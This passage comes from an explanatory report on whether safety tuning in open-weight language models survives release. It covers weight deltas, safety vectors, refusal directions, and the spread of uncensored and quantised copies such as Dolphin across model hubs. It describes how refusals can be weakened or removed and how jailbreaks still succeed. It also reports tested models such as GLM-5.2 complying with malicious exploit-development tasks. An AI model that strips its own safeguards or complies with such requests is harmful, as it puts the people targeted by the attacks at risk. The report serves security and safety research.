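# Weight Deltas in Public Repositories: Can the Safety Tuning of Open-Weight Models Be Trusted After Release?

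## Open weights, safety tuning and model hubs

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss, all of which are large language models, systems that generate text. Before publishing such a model, the developer usually trains it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. After release, anyone can train the model further, weaken or remove that behaviour, and publish the result under a new name.

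Most people who download open-weight models have ordinary reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can host a model privately without sending data back to the developer, adapt it to a particular job, and count on nobody changing or withdrawing it. Open-weight models are also often cheaper. At advertised prices, one long simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 to run on Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 on the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

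### Weights, pretraining and tuning

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. It takes in text as a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then multiplies and adds, using the weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. One Qwen model from July 2025 has 235 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 470 gigabytes, which is too much for a laptop but manageable for a file-hosting website.

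Pretraining is the first stage in setting the weights, which start out more or less random. The developer's software shows the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over trillions of tokens. This penalty is larger when the model gives a lower probability to the token xₜ that followed the earlier ones. Most of what a model can do seems to come from this stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites several studies which indicate that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and others which show that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

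In the narrow sense, a base model is one that has had pretraining but no safety tuning. In the wider sense, it is any model used as the starting point for another. A base model in the narrow sense continues text, so when given an exam question it may write the answer, or it may write more exam questions, because they often follow one another on a page.

Tuning further adjusts the pretrained weights on a much smaller dataset, chosen to demonstrate the desired behaviour. Developers commonly begin with example conversations, which teach the model to respond to instructions. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training shifts the weights towards producing outputs like the highly rated ones. Safety tuning is the part of this work that teaches the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Some of it is adversarial,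 meaning that developers write attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. A weight delta is the tuned weights minus the starting weights.

If a user asks how to break into a company's server, a base model will probably continue in the style of whatever hacking forum or textbook the question resembles, while a safety-tuned model will usually decline. Both models still have the relevant information in their weights. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model and training a model that already has it to resist misuse. Refusal training is the second approach, and it mostly changes what the model does with what it learned in pretraining.

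Safety tuning is also imperfect in models that nobody has modified. Human ratings can be inconsistent or wrong, and developers find it hard to specify the behaviour they want in every situation. Bengio and colleagues report that, in developers' own tests, attackers using only specially written inputs got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

### Which safeguards remain after a download

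Trained refusals are one of three kinds of safeguard on a commercial service. The second is filters outside the model, typically separate classifiers that read the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. The third is control over access. Because the model runs on the company's own servers and users reach it online, the company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts, fix faults and withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

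Filters and refusals are separate mechanisms. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, used versions of three closed American models with the "system-level" safeguards switched off for the capability measurements in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The "model-level" safeguards, which are in the weights, stayed on.

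Refusal training is the only safeguard contained in the weights themselves, and AISI describes it as "often easily reversible" for someone who has them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is well worth doing, but a user who runs the model at home can disable the filter simply by not running it. The developer also loses control over access, because the model runs on the user's computer instead of the company's server, and cannot recall copies that people already have.

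Even when a released model still refuses harmful requests, its refusals can be inconsistent. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that involved developing a working exploit for a flaw in a browser's code engine. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is, because it tested only prompting, and anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals altogether. AISI's testers hardly needed to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally declined a hacking task but complied after they asked again a few times.

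Open-weight models can still run with filters or monitoring. Many companies host them as a service and can add their own controls, but these apply only to that host's customers. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 through any such service, and warned that doing so might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Microsoft and NVIDIA conclude in a joint paper on managing these models, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that safeguards run by a provider "are no longer universally enforceable", so an organisation that runs the weights itself may have to supply its own.

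### Open-weight is not open-source

People use the terms "open-source" and "open-weight" loosely. Z.ai calls GLM-5.2 the strongest "open-source" model on coding benchmarks, while CAISI describes the same model as open-weight. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* describes an open-source release as one that includes the source code and full training data along with the weights. In an open-weight release, which is more common, the developer withholds the training data and training code.

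When a developer releases only the weights, outsiders must infer from the model's behaviour how it was taught to refuse. If they also had the training data and code, they could in principle study that process directly and perhaps repeat it. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, raise this concern about Chinese open-weight models in particular. They say there is no guarantee of the integrity of the training pipeline, and that somebody may have included specific tuning for reasons outsiders cannot see. The same concern applies to any developer that withholds its training data, wherever it is based.

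### What a hub repository contains

Most people get open weights from a model hub, a public site that hosts model files. The largest is Hugging Face, where each model has a repository, in effect a folder with a public page, under the name of the account that uploaded it. Z.ai's own copy of GLM-5.2 is at "zai-org/GLM-5.2", and a stranger's altered version would have the same kind of page under a different account name.

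The weight files take up nearly all the space. For a large model, the publisher splits them into dozens of pieces and adds small files that describe the model's structure and how it divides text into tokens. A publisher may offer the same model at several levels of numerical precision. A quantised copy stores each weight in fewer bits to run on cheaper hardware. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a copy with 8 bits per weight over the 16-bit original because Z.ai itself appeared to serve that version to users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check that the compression had not seriously damaged the model. It could not check refusals in the same way because Z.ai had published no safeguard results.

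The model card is the text on the repository's front page, written by the publisher. A good card covers what the model is for, how the developer trained and tested it, and how to run it. Instructions for running a model can affect its test scores. CAISI used a prompt format from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. A bad card may be a single line or a copy of somebody else's card.

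Two labels on a model's page help people and software sort models. The first is the licence tag, which names the terms of use but does not enforce them. These terms vary. The research organisation Epoch AI lists GLM-5 as open for unrestricted use, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open with restrictions, and an older Chinese model, Baichuan1-7B, as open for non-commercial use only. The second label is the declared base model, which names the model the publisher started from. Hugging Face uses it to link a derivative to its parent. The publisher also fills in this field, and can leave it blank or get it wrong.

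The page has a version history. Every upload or edit creates a new entry with its own identifier, so a user can request an exact version and get the same files next year. Someone who requests the model by name alone normally gets the newest version.

A publisher can also gate a repository, so that visitors must log in, accept conditions and share contact details before they can download the files. The publisher may also choose to approve each request by hand. Gating gives the publisher some of the access control that closed developers have, but only until the files are downloaded. The licence may forbid sharing them after that, but nothing in the files stops a person from uploading them somewhere without a gate.

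### How far open models trail closed ones

The importance of a missing safeguard depends on what the model can do. Epoch AI measures capability with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is fairly generous to open models, because they have to come out ahead in only 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers optimise for the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

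AISI's figures cover only hacking skills. In July 2026 it put the leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On long simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, though AISI considers that comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. CAISI's separate evaluation similarly found GLM-5.2 level with a four-month-old closed model on cyber tasks and a six-month-old one overall.

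Later figures do not settle whether the gap is still closing. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed the top open model, by then GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index, but warned that some scores rest on only a few tests. This lag is longer than AISI's estimate, but the two estimates use different tests and may also measure the lag to different end dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows how much the end date can matter. By his count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. The 2026 evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more exact than three to seven months.

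AISI treats the lag as time for defenders of computer systems to prepare. It also cautions that its July result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. By October, GLM-5.3 was just short of GPT-5.5 on Epoch's cyber index and somewhat further behind Mythos Preview. If open models catch up, their weights will be on a hub alongside thousands of files that other people have made from earlier releases, with no safeguards beyond any refusals the models were trained to give.

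How do altered weights spread from one repository to the next? Who can change a safety-tuned model, how much money and skill does it take, and how much of the tuning remains afterward? Someone who finds the model file a year later has the more practical problem of deciding what they can still trust about its origin and behavior.

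## What a weight delta is and how much of the alignment it holds

If W_start stands for a model's weights before a round of training and W_tuned for its weights afterwards, the weight delta is

D = W_tuned − W_start

Anyone with the starting weights can add the delta and recover the tuned model, since W_start + D = W_tuned. The software works one position at a time, so both models need the same structure, with each weight in the same place.

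Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are grids of numbers. Real ones have thousands of rows and columns, but the arithmetic is the same for a grid of two by two:

| Position | W_start | W_tuned | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| Row 1, column 2 | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |

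When the model runs, each matrix produces one output per row by multiplying the inputs by the numbers in that row and adding the results. For inputs of 2 and 1, the starting matrix gives 0.50 × 2 − 0.20 × 1 = 0.80 from its first row and 1.00 from its second. The delta gives 0.05 and −0.06 for the same inputs. Adding the two sets of outputs gives 0.85 and 0.94, the same as the tuned matrix. A server can therefore keep one copy of the starting model in memory with several deltas, and combine their outputs as requests arrive.

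Outputs add up like this only within a single matrix. Between matrices, the model applies operations that don't preserve sums, so a delta's effect on the final answer depends on the weights it is added to.

### Why the starting model has to match

A delta does not work as a model on its own, because it leaves out everything the starting model learned in pretraining. A user who ran the last column of the table as a model would get meaningless output.

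Stanford published its Alpaca-7B model as a delta. Alpaca is a version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers tuned in 2023 to follow instructions. Its Hugging Face repository holds what they call a weight diff, which lets people rebuild the model without Stanford distributing Meta's weights. A user first converts the original LLaMA weights into Hugging Face's format so that they are arranged in the same way as the diff. The user then downloads the diff and runs a recovery script on both sets of files. The script saves the recovered weights to a new folder, and Alpaca can then be loaded like any other model.

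Nothing in the arithmetic stops someone from adding a diff to the wrong model, as long as the shapes match. If V is another model's weights, the result is

V + D = W_tuned + (V − W_start)

which is the intended model plus the entire difference between the two starting points. Suppose V has 0.90 in the top left corner. Adding 0.03 gives 0.93 where the tuned model has 0.53, an error more than ten times as large as the change that training made. If V is unrelated to the starting model, the user ends up with V plus a little noise. If V is a close relative, such as an updated release from the same developer, the outcome may be useful.

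It isn't always obvious which model to subtract. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* that DeepSeek built its 8B Llama model from the Llama 3.1 base model, but its 70B one from Llama 3.3, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Subtracting a Llama base model from the 70B model would give a difference that mixed Meta's tuning with DeepSeek's.

### Full differences, adapters and compressed deltas

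A full difference has one number for every weight, so at the same precision it takes up as much space as the model, about 13.5 gigabytes for Llama 2-7B. There are two common ways to make the file smaller.

One way to make a delta smaller is to restrict the training so that only a simple kind of change is possible. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the starting matrix alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the delta, D = BA. The rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A. With a rank of 16, every row of the delta is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A. For a matrix of 4096 by 4096, B and A together hold 4096 × 16 + 16 × 4096 = 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than the 16,777,216 in the full delta. The file containing them is called an adapter, and a user loads it on top of the base model it was made for. Like any other delta, it may carry a backdoor, a hidden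 behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present.

The other way is to train without that restriction and compress the delta afterwards. In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues first tried a low-rank approximation. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions and ranks them by how much of the matrix each accounts for, and kept only the top few. It worked badly, because deltas from full fine-tuning, in which every weight is free to change, turned out to be "fairly high-rank". In their example, Llama 2-7B scores 13.6 on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, and its chat version scores 22.7. With a rank-16 approximation of the delta between them, the score was 5.1, and with rank 128 it was 11.8, both lower than with no delta at all.

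For each matrix, their own method stores only whether each entry of the delta is positive or negative, plus a single scale α, which is the average size of the entries. In the two-by-two example, α is 0.025, so the compressed delta is +0.025, −0.025, −0.025 and +0.025. A calibration on 800 passages of generic web text then adjusts the scales to bring the compressed model's outputs closer to the original's. This takes about ten minutes for a 70B model. The rebuilt Llama chat model scored 20.2 on the maths test. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation over several turns, it scored 6.47, compared with 6.56 for the original.

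At two bytes per number, the sizes for one matrix are:

| Form of the delta | Contents for a 4096 × 4096 matrix | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference | 16,777,216 numbers | 33.6 MB |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 131,072 numbers | 0.26 MB |
| Adapter, rank 128 | 1,048,576 numbers | 2.1 MB |
| One-bit delta | 16,777,216 signs and one scale | 2.1 MB |

The saving over a whole model is somewhat smaller because Liu and colleagues leave the first and last layers uncompressed. The delta for Llama 2-7B shrinks to 1.24 gigabytes, and the delta for Llama 2-70B shrinks from about 138 gigabytes to 9. Later work has tried to compress deltas better by changing what they are measured against. When several tuned models share a parent, *Dynamic Base model Shift for Delta Compression* (2025) measures each model's delta from a point between the pretrained weights and the average of the tuned models. A tuned model's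 delta therefore depends on the reference chosen.

BitDelta's success on 17 tuned models suggests that most of what tuning teaches depends much more on the direction the weights move than on exactly how far. It is unclear whether that includes refusals, because Liu and colleagues did not ask the compressed models for anything harmful. They compressed models with safety training, including Llama 2 Chat, but tested them on truthfulness, maths, conversation and common sense.

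### Merges, quantised copies and system prompts

Model hubs also carry merges, which look similar to deltas but are complete models made by combining the weights of several others. A merge may average those weights or add two deltas to one base at chosen strengths, as in W_start + aD₁ + bD₂. The file contains only the totals, so without the original models or deltas, nobody can tell whether a total of 0.07 came from 0.03 and 0.04 or from 0.09 and −0.02. Merges were already common in 2024. Liu and colleagues looked at 2,307 language models on a public leaderboard and found that fewer than 20% were reported to use LoRA alone. Most of the rest were full fine-tunes or merges.

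Subtracting a quantised copy from the original gives only rounding errors, not changes made by training. Rounding can also distort a real delta, because tuning often changes weights very little. Rounding both models in the worked example to one decimal place would make them identical, so the delta would be zero everywhere. Real quantisation methods round more carefully, but it is still best to compute a delta from the most precise copies available.

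A system prompt is text that an operator places before the conversation, such as an instruction to decline questions about weapons. It can change a model's behaviour a lot without changing any weights, so the delta is zero. Whoever runs the model can delete the prompt.

### Publishing both models publishes the delta

Once a starting model and its tuned version are both public, anyone can compute the delta by downloading the two sets of weights and subtracting one from the other, even if the developer never uploaded the delta as a file. This requires no training, data or help from the developer.

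Cao and colleagues at Meta did this with the public base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. They present it as a convenience for people who build on open models, since developers often release both versions. It is also convenient for someone who wants to study the safety tuning in order to weaken it. But someone who only wants a model without safety tuning doesn't need the delta, because subtracting D from the tuned model gives back the base model, which is already on the hub.

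Outsiders can't compute the original delta if the developer keeps the base model private, but they can still measure changes they make to the weights themselves. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a "safety vector", a direction in the weights associated with safety, by briefly training an already tuned model on harmful answers and reversing the sign of the resulting change. This requires no access to the untuned model, but the estimate may differ from the change made by the developer's own training.

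### Adding and subtracting safety

The difference D between an aligned model and its base contains every change that tuning made to the weights, so in one sense it is the alignment by definition. Some researchers treat it as more or less that, something that can be stored, scaled or moved. For D to be a useful stand-in for alignment, adding more of it should make a model safer and subtracting it should make a model less safe. It should also contain little apart from safety and still work on other models.

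In *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum* (2024), Shahriar, Qi and colleagues tested the effect of scaling a weight delta. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. They subtracted the original weights from the trained ones to get what they call an alignment vector, D, then added it back to the original weights at different strengths, λ, giving W_start + λD. The original model gave the safe answer a higher probability in 53% of test pairs, close to chance, and the model at λ = 1 did so in 93%.

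The second figure, 0.93, shows that the training worked but tells us nothing new about the vector, because at λ = 1 the sum is the tuned model. Between 0 and 1 the model became gradually safer, so somebody with the delta can strengthen or weaken the safety tuning without retraining. Negative values gave mixed results, and even strongly negative ones did not make the model consistently prefer unsafe answers, so subtracting a safety delta is not the same as training a model to be harmful. The experiment covers only one model, which had already been through instruction tuning, and it scores a choice between two prewritten answers. A model could do well on that test and still write something dangerous when asked.

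Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, got a smoother response in both directions with a different kind of vector. They trained one copy of a model to prefer harmless answers and another to prefer harmful ones, using the same data with the labels swapped, and subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's. They made a helpfulness vector in the same way. Adding both vectors to Llama-3.2-3B raised its harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59 and its helpfulness score from 0.25 to 1.39, as measured by models trained on human judgements. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the method also scored higher on both measures than two simpler DPO baselines, though the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison scored higher for harmlessness on the Llama models.

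Liang and colleagues also tested an ordinary delta, the tuned-minus-start difference, by adding only the changes from the "good" training. Llama-3.2-3B's harmlessness score rose to 1.97 instead of 3.59, or about 70% of the full gain. If training a model to be harmful were the exact reverse of training it to be harmless, including the changes from harmful training would have added only strength. They checked this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. The similarity between the harmless and harmful changes was between −0.47 and −0.68 on the three models, so they point in broadly opposite directions, but each contains something the other doesn't. This may be why Shahriar and colleagues could not produce a reliably unsafe model by reversing their vector.

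The training method also affects how consistent the harmlessness vectors are across random seeds. Three DPO runs with different seeds gave almost identical vectors, with an average similarity of 0.999, but the average for reinforcement learning was only 0.208. The ordinary one-sided deltas agreed much better, at about 0.90, so the disagreement comes largely from subtracting one noisy run from another. Still, a developer that repeated its safety training by reinforcement learning would probably get a somewhat different delta, and perhaps much the same behaviour.

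### What else is in the difference

The main objection to calling the delta "the alignment" is that, besides refusals, tuning teaches a model how to format an answer, how to use tools and when to stop.

Cao and colleagues' scores for Llama 3 show how much of a model's usefulness comes from this stage. The 8B base model scored 40.0 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and the tuned version scored 66.2. On the school maths test, the 70B base model scored 4.4 and the tuned version 93.3. The 8B base model scored 50.3 on the same maths test, so the 70B base model probably knew some arithmetic but did not answer in the form the test expects, and tuning probably fixed that. The delta for the 70B model therefore contains a great deal about how to give an answer, and somebody who removed all of it to get rid of the refusals would lose that too.

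A delta can also change behaviour outside the domain it was trained on. Besides their safety vector, Shahriar and colleagues made one by training the model on medical questions to prefer expert answers over vague or evasive ones. When they subtracted it at a strength of 1.2, the model came to favour evasive answers in medicine, as intended, but also in 77% of financial questions and 74% of legal ones. Its preference for safe answers hardly changed. The vector seems to have captured a general willingness to give expert answers.

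Zhou and colleagues found something similar in a delta made specifically for safety. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, and its refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 87% to 98%. The same delta lowered the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.3 to 20.0 and on IFEval from 81.7 to 35.0, but its general knowledge score didn't change.

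They then tried to separate the two. They ran the original model on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals and recorded the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They found the main directions in these activations, kept only the part of the delta that lay along them, a low-rank "safety subspace", and added it to the original model. The refusal rate was again 98%, but the reasoning score was now 68.5 and the IFEval score 81.9, both about the same as before any of the training. Zhou and colleagues mostly use the technique to repair models whose refusals have weakened in later training, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as well as Llama. The jailbreak experiment is the better evidence of what a delta contains, because its vector is actually the tuned weights minus the starting weights.

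An even smaller change can be enough. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, do not use a tuning delta at all. They compare a model's average activations on 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions and call the difference the safety direction, s. They then edit each matrix that feeds into the model's main stream of activations:

W_new = W + α s wᵀ

Here w is the average of the matrix's rows and α sets the strength. The added part has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of a single row. The edit raised the refusal rate on 550 harmful instructions in each of nine models that already had safety tuning, for example from 81.3% to 99.5% for Yi-6B-Chat and from 79.5% to 92.7% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Most models still answered nearly all harmless requests, though the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, dropped from 98.6% to 91.4%.

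The edit also worked on Dolphin models, whose makers had tuned them to ignore safety restrictions. These models refused so rarely that Abu Shairah and colleagues had to add a system prompt telling them to reject harmful requests before they could measure a refusal direction. They then wrote that direction into the weights and removed the prompt. The 8B Llama version of Dolphin went from refusing 65.8% of the harmful instructions to refusing all of them. But a well-known family of jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character without rules, still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%. A high refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of alignment in general, because a model that refuses every plain harmful request can still be easy to jailbreak.

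Abu Shairah and colleagues show that a rank-one edit can strengthen refusals, but this does not mean that the safety tuning in a released model is a rank-one delta. The developer's training could have produced those refusals through changes that are much more spread out.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined the developer's delta directly in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* and found evidence against a separate safety component. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights and identified the directions that account for most of the difference. They then trained each aligned model further, once on maths problems and once on harmful answers. If those directions were specific to safety, training on harmful answers should have affected them differently from training on maths.

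Harmful training and maths training had the same share of their changes in the top directions, and that share was no larger than for directions picked at random. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each change that lay in the top directions, it tended to have more effect than an equally large part elsewhere, on both maths and harmfulness. They conclude that a model's behaviour is sensitive to any kind of change in these directions. The extra effect was sometimes slight. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a five-point scale, against 3.55 and 3.56 for the two random controls, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B scored between its two controls.

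They also tried using the delta to filter out what models had learned from harmful examples while keeping their maths skill. They trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the alignment directions. Harmfulness and maths skill fell together, and maths skill fell faster than when they removed random directions. The results were similar when they replaced the general alignment delta with one from training on safe answers only.

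These findings seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' claim that the safety subspace is isolated from general ability, but the two papers define the subspace differently. Ponkshe and colleagues take the largest directions in the delta, regardless of their effect. Zhou and colleagues take directions that are active when the model refuses harmful requests, and use them to pick out part of the delta. Refusals could depend on a small part of the delta that isn't among its largest directions. However, Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and helpful prompts produce overlapping activations, which counts against a clean separation under either definition. Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak test covers only one model and two sets of harmful prompts, so it doesn't show that the same filter would generally separate safety from ability.

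It is therefore wrong to say that the delta is the alignment and nothing else. A weaker claim holds up reasonably well, that the delta contains the refusals and that someone with a few dozen suitable prompts may be able to change them without much effect on the rest. That is enough to matter for security, because a person who wants to remove the refusals doesn't need to understand or isolate everything else the model learned in tuning.

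### Moving a delta to a related model

If V is an updated base model, adding an old delta gives V + D, which combines the old tuning with the developer's later changes to pretraining. This often works well. Cao and colleagues added the Llama 3 delta to the Llama 3.1 base model. At 70B, the result averaged about 95% of the performance of Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1. At 8B, the IFEval score rose from 32.3 to 72.3, slightly above the official version's 71.5. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports that adding the newer Llama 3.1 delta to the older Llama 3.0 base model also produces a model that follows instructions well.

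The details suggest that a transplanted delta carries over the old training and little else. On a test of competition maths, Cao and colleagues' 70B hybrid scored 49.8, close to the tuned Llama 3's 50.0 and well below the tuned Llama 3.1's 66.2. Meta had evidently improved its tuning between the two releases, and the old delta lacked that improvement. Safety tuning may behave the same way, in which case a newer base model with an older delta would have at best the older model's refusals, along with any weaknesses the developer has since fixed.

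That remains a guess, because Cao and colleagues' benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, code, tool use and following instructions, but not refusals. A hybrid could pass all of them while refusing less than either parent model. Success with one delta also doesn't guarantee success with another. The Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 deltas resemble each other, which Cao and colleagues attribute to shared training data. But the delta of DeepSeek's 8B model has a similarity of nearly zero to Meta's, even though both turn the same base model into one that answers questions.

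Deltas can also move between models that have the same parent but different tuning. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) trained small student models to imitate larger ones, starting from two tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, and added the resulting deltas to other tuned versions. One delta worked as well as direct training on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, while the other did slightly worse on unfamiliar ones. This paper, too, studied skill rather than safety.

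Shahriar and colleagues come closest to testing how such a transfer affects safety. They took the medical, financial and legal vectors they had made from ordinary Mistral and added them to a safety-trained sibling model. As they raised the strength of the medical vector from −1 to 1, the model's preference for expert medical answers rose by 0.81, while its preference for safe answers varied by no more than 0.11. Adding a skill delta to a safety-tuned model might therefore preserve most of its safety, at least when the delta comes from a closely related model and nobody designed it to do harm.

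## How deltas and modified models spread through public repositories

Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023 under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use and barred them from passing the weights on. This was a problem for anyone who wanted to share a tuned version, because its weights were still mostly Meta's. Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three of the best-known tuned versions, therefore reached the public as weight deltas.

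Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues announced *Alpaca*, the first of these, in March 2023. They had trained LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model, for less than $600. They published the data and the recipe at once but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance, so the weight diff came later. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because of Meta's licence and OpenAI's ban on using its model to develop competitors. They also wrote that they had "not designed adequate safety measures". Their online demo had a content filter and a watermark, but they acknowledged that people could get around both once they had the weights.

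CarperAI, a research team, released StableVicuna in April 2023. It is Vicuna 13B trained further by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its delta starts from LLaMA. If D₁ is the change from LLaMA to Vicuna and D₂ the change from Vicuna to StableVicuna, the delta is D₁ + D₂, so a user can rebuild the model by adding the delta to LLaMA, without needing Vicuna. The human judgements used in this further training covered harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so D₂ probably includes some safety tuning. The *StableVicuna* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a database that rates how open models are, quotes CarperAI's warning that the delta is unusable without LLaMA.

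Under this arrangement, Meta was supposed to decide who could use the tuned models. Only researchers with approved access to LLaMA were meant to be able to rebuild Alpaca. But the LLaMA weights had already leaked by the time Stanford announced Alpaca, and the European Open Source AI Index describes a leaked version as "in wide circulation". A delta works just as well with a leaked copy as with an approved one. Publishing deltas meant that Stanford and CarperAI did not distribute Meta's weights, but from the start it did little to limit who could run the tuned models. Anyone who had rebuilt a tuned model could also upload the complete version, in breach of the licence, so that others did not need to rebuild it.

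### Complete models replace deltas

Rebuilding a model from a delta was inconvenient even for people with permission. The legal reason for using deltas largely disappeared in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let people modify the model and share the result, subject to conditions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, call that licence "relatively permissive" and suggest that it helped make Llama the most common starting point for uncensored models. Of the 5,294 such models for which they found a configuration file, 2,820 had Llama's architecture. Alibaba's Qwen 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B came out within about two months of Llama 2.

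Under a licence like this, anyone who tunes a model can upload the whole model, and others can run it without a second set of files. People still publish adapters, mainly because they are small and take little compute to train. Of 562 uncensored models whose makers said how they had trained them, Lin and colleagues found that 492 used LoRA or its variant QLoRA, which saves memory by training the adapter on top of a quantised copy of the base model. The maker can then upload the adapter by itself or merge it into the base model and upload the result.

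### From a maker to an application

Several people or organizations often handle a modified model before anyone uses it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, includes the example of Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral. The developer of the Dolphin family started with Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, and tuned it on conversations with the refusals filtered out, so it learned to follow instructions but not to refuse them. The developer then uploaded the result to Hugging Face.

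The next step is usually a quantised copy. The most common format is GGUF, which lets a model run on an ordinary computer without a large graphics card. Quantising a model with 8 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. This compression seems to preserve uncensored behaviour. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of 12 compressed models, which answered 68% of harmful prompts, compared with 72% before compression.

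Copies also move from Hugging Face to other registries. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has its own catalogue, which includes Dolphin. A user can therefore download Dolphin with a single command and never see the original Hugging Face page, with its model card and licence tag.

The last step is building an application on a modified model. One GitHub user published a hacking assistant and a malware generator that both run on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral and required no further change to its weights. According to 10a Labs, the malicious part came from the prompts, the connected software and the interface.

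By this stage, users may not know which model they are using. Lin and colleagues found from customer discussions that two models offered by Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, were quantised copies of Dolphin, one from a Mistral version and the other from a Llama 3 version. A separate account had made both copies. Muah.AI called them "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", which Lin and colleagues think was meant to hide their origins.

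### How many copies there are

10a Labs tried to measure this whole chain. It searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then sorted them into categories and rejected about 30% as irrelevant, which left 12,360:

| Type of repository | Number |
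|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 |
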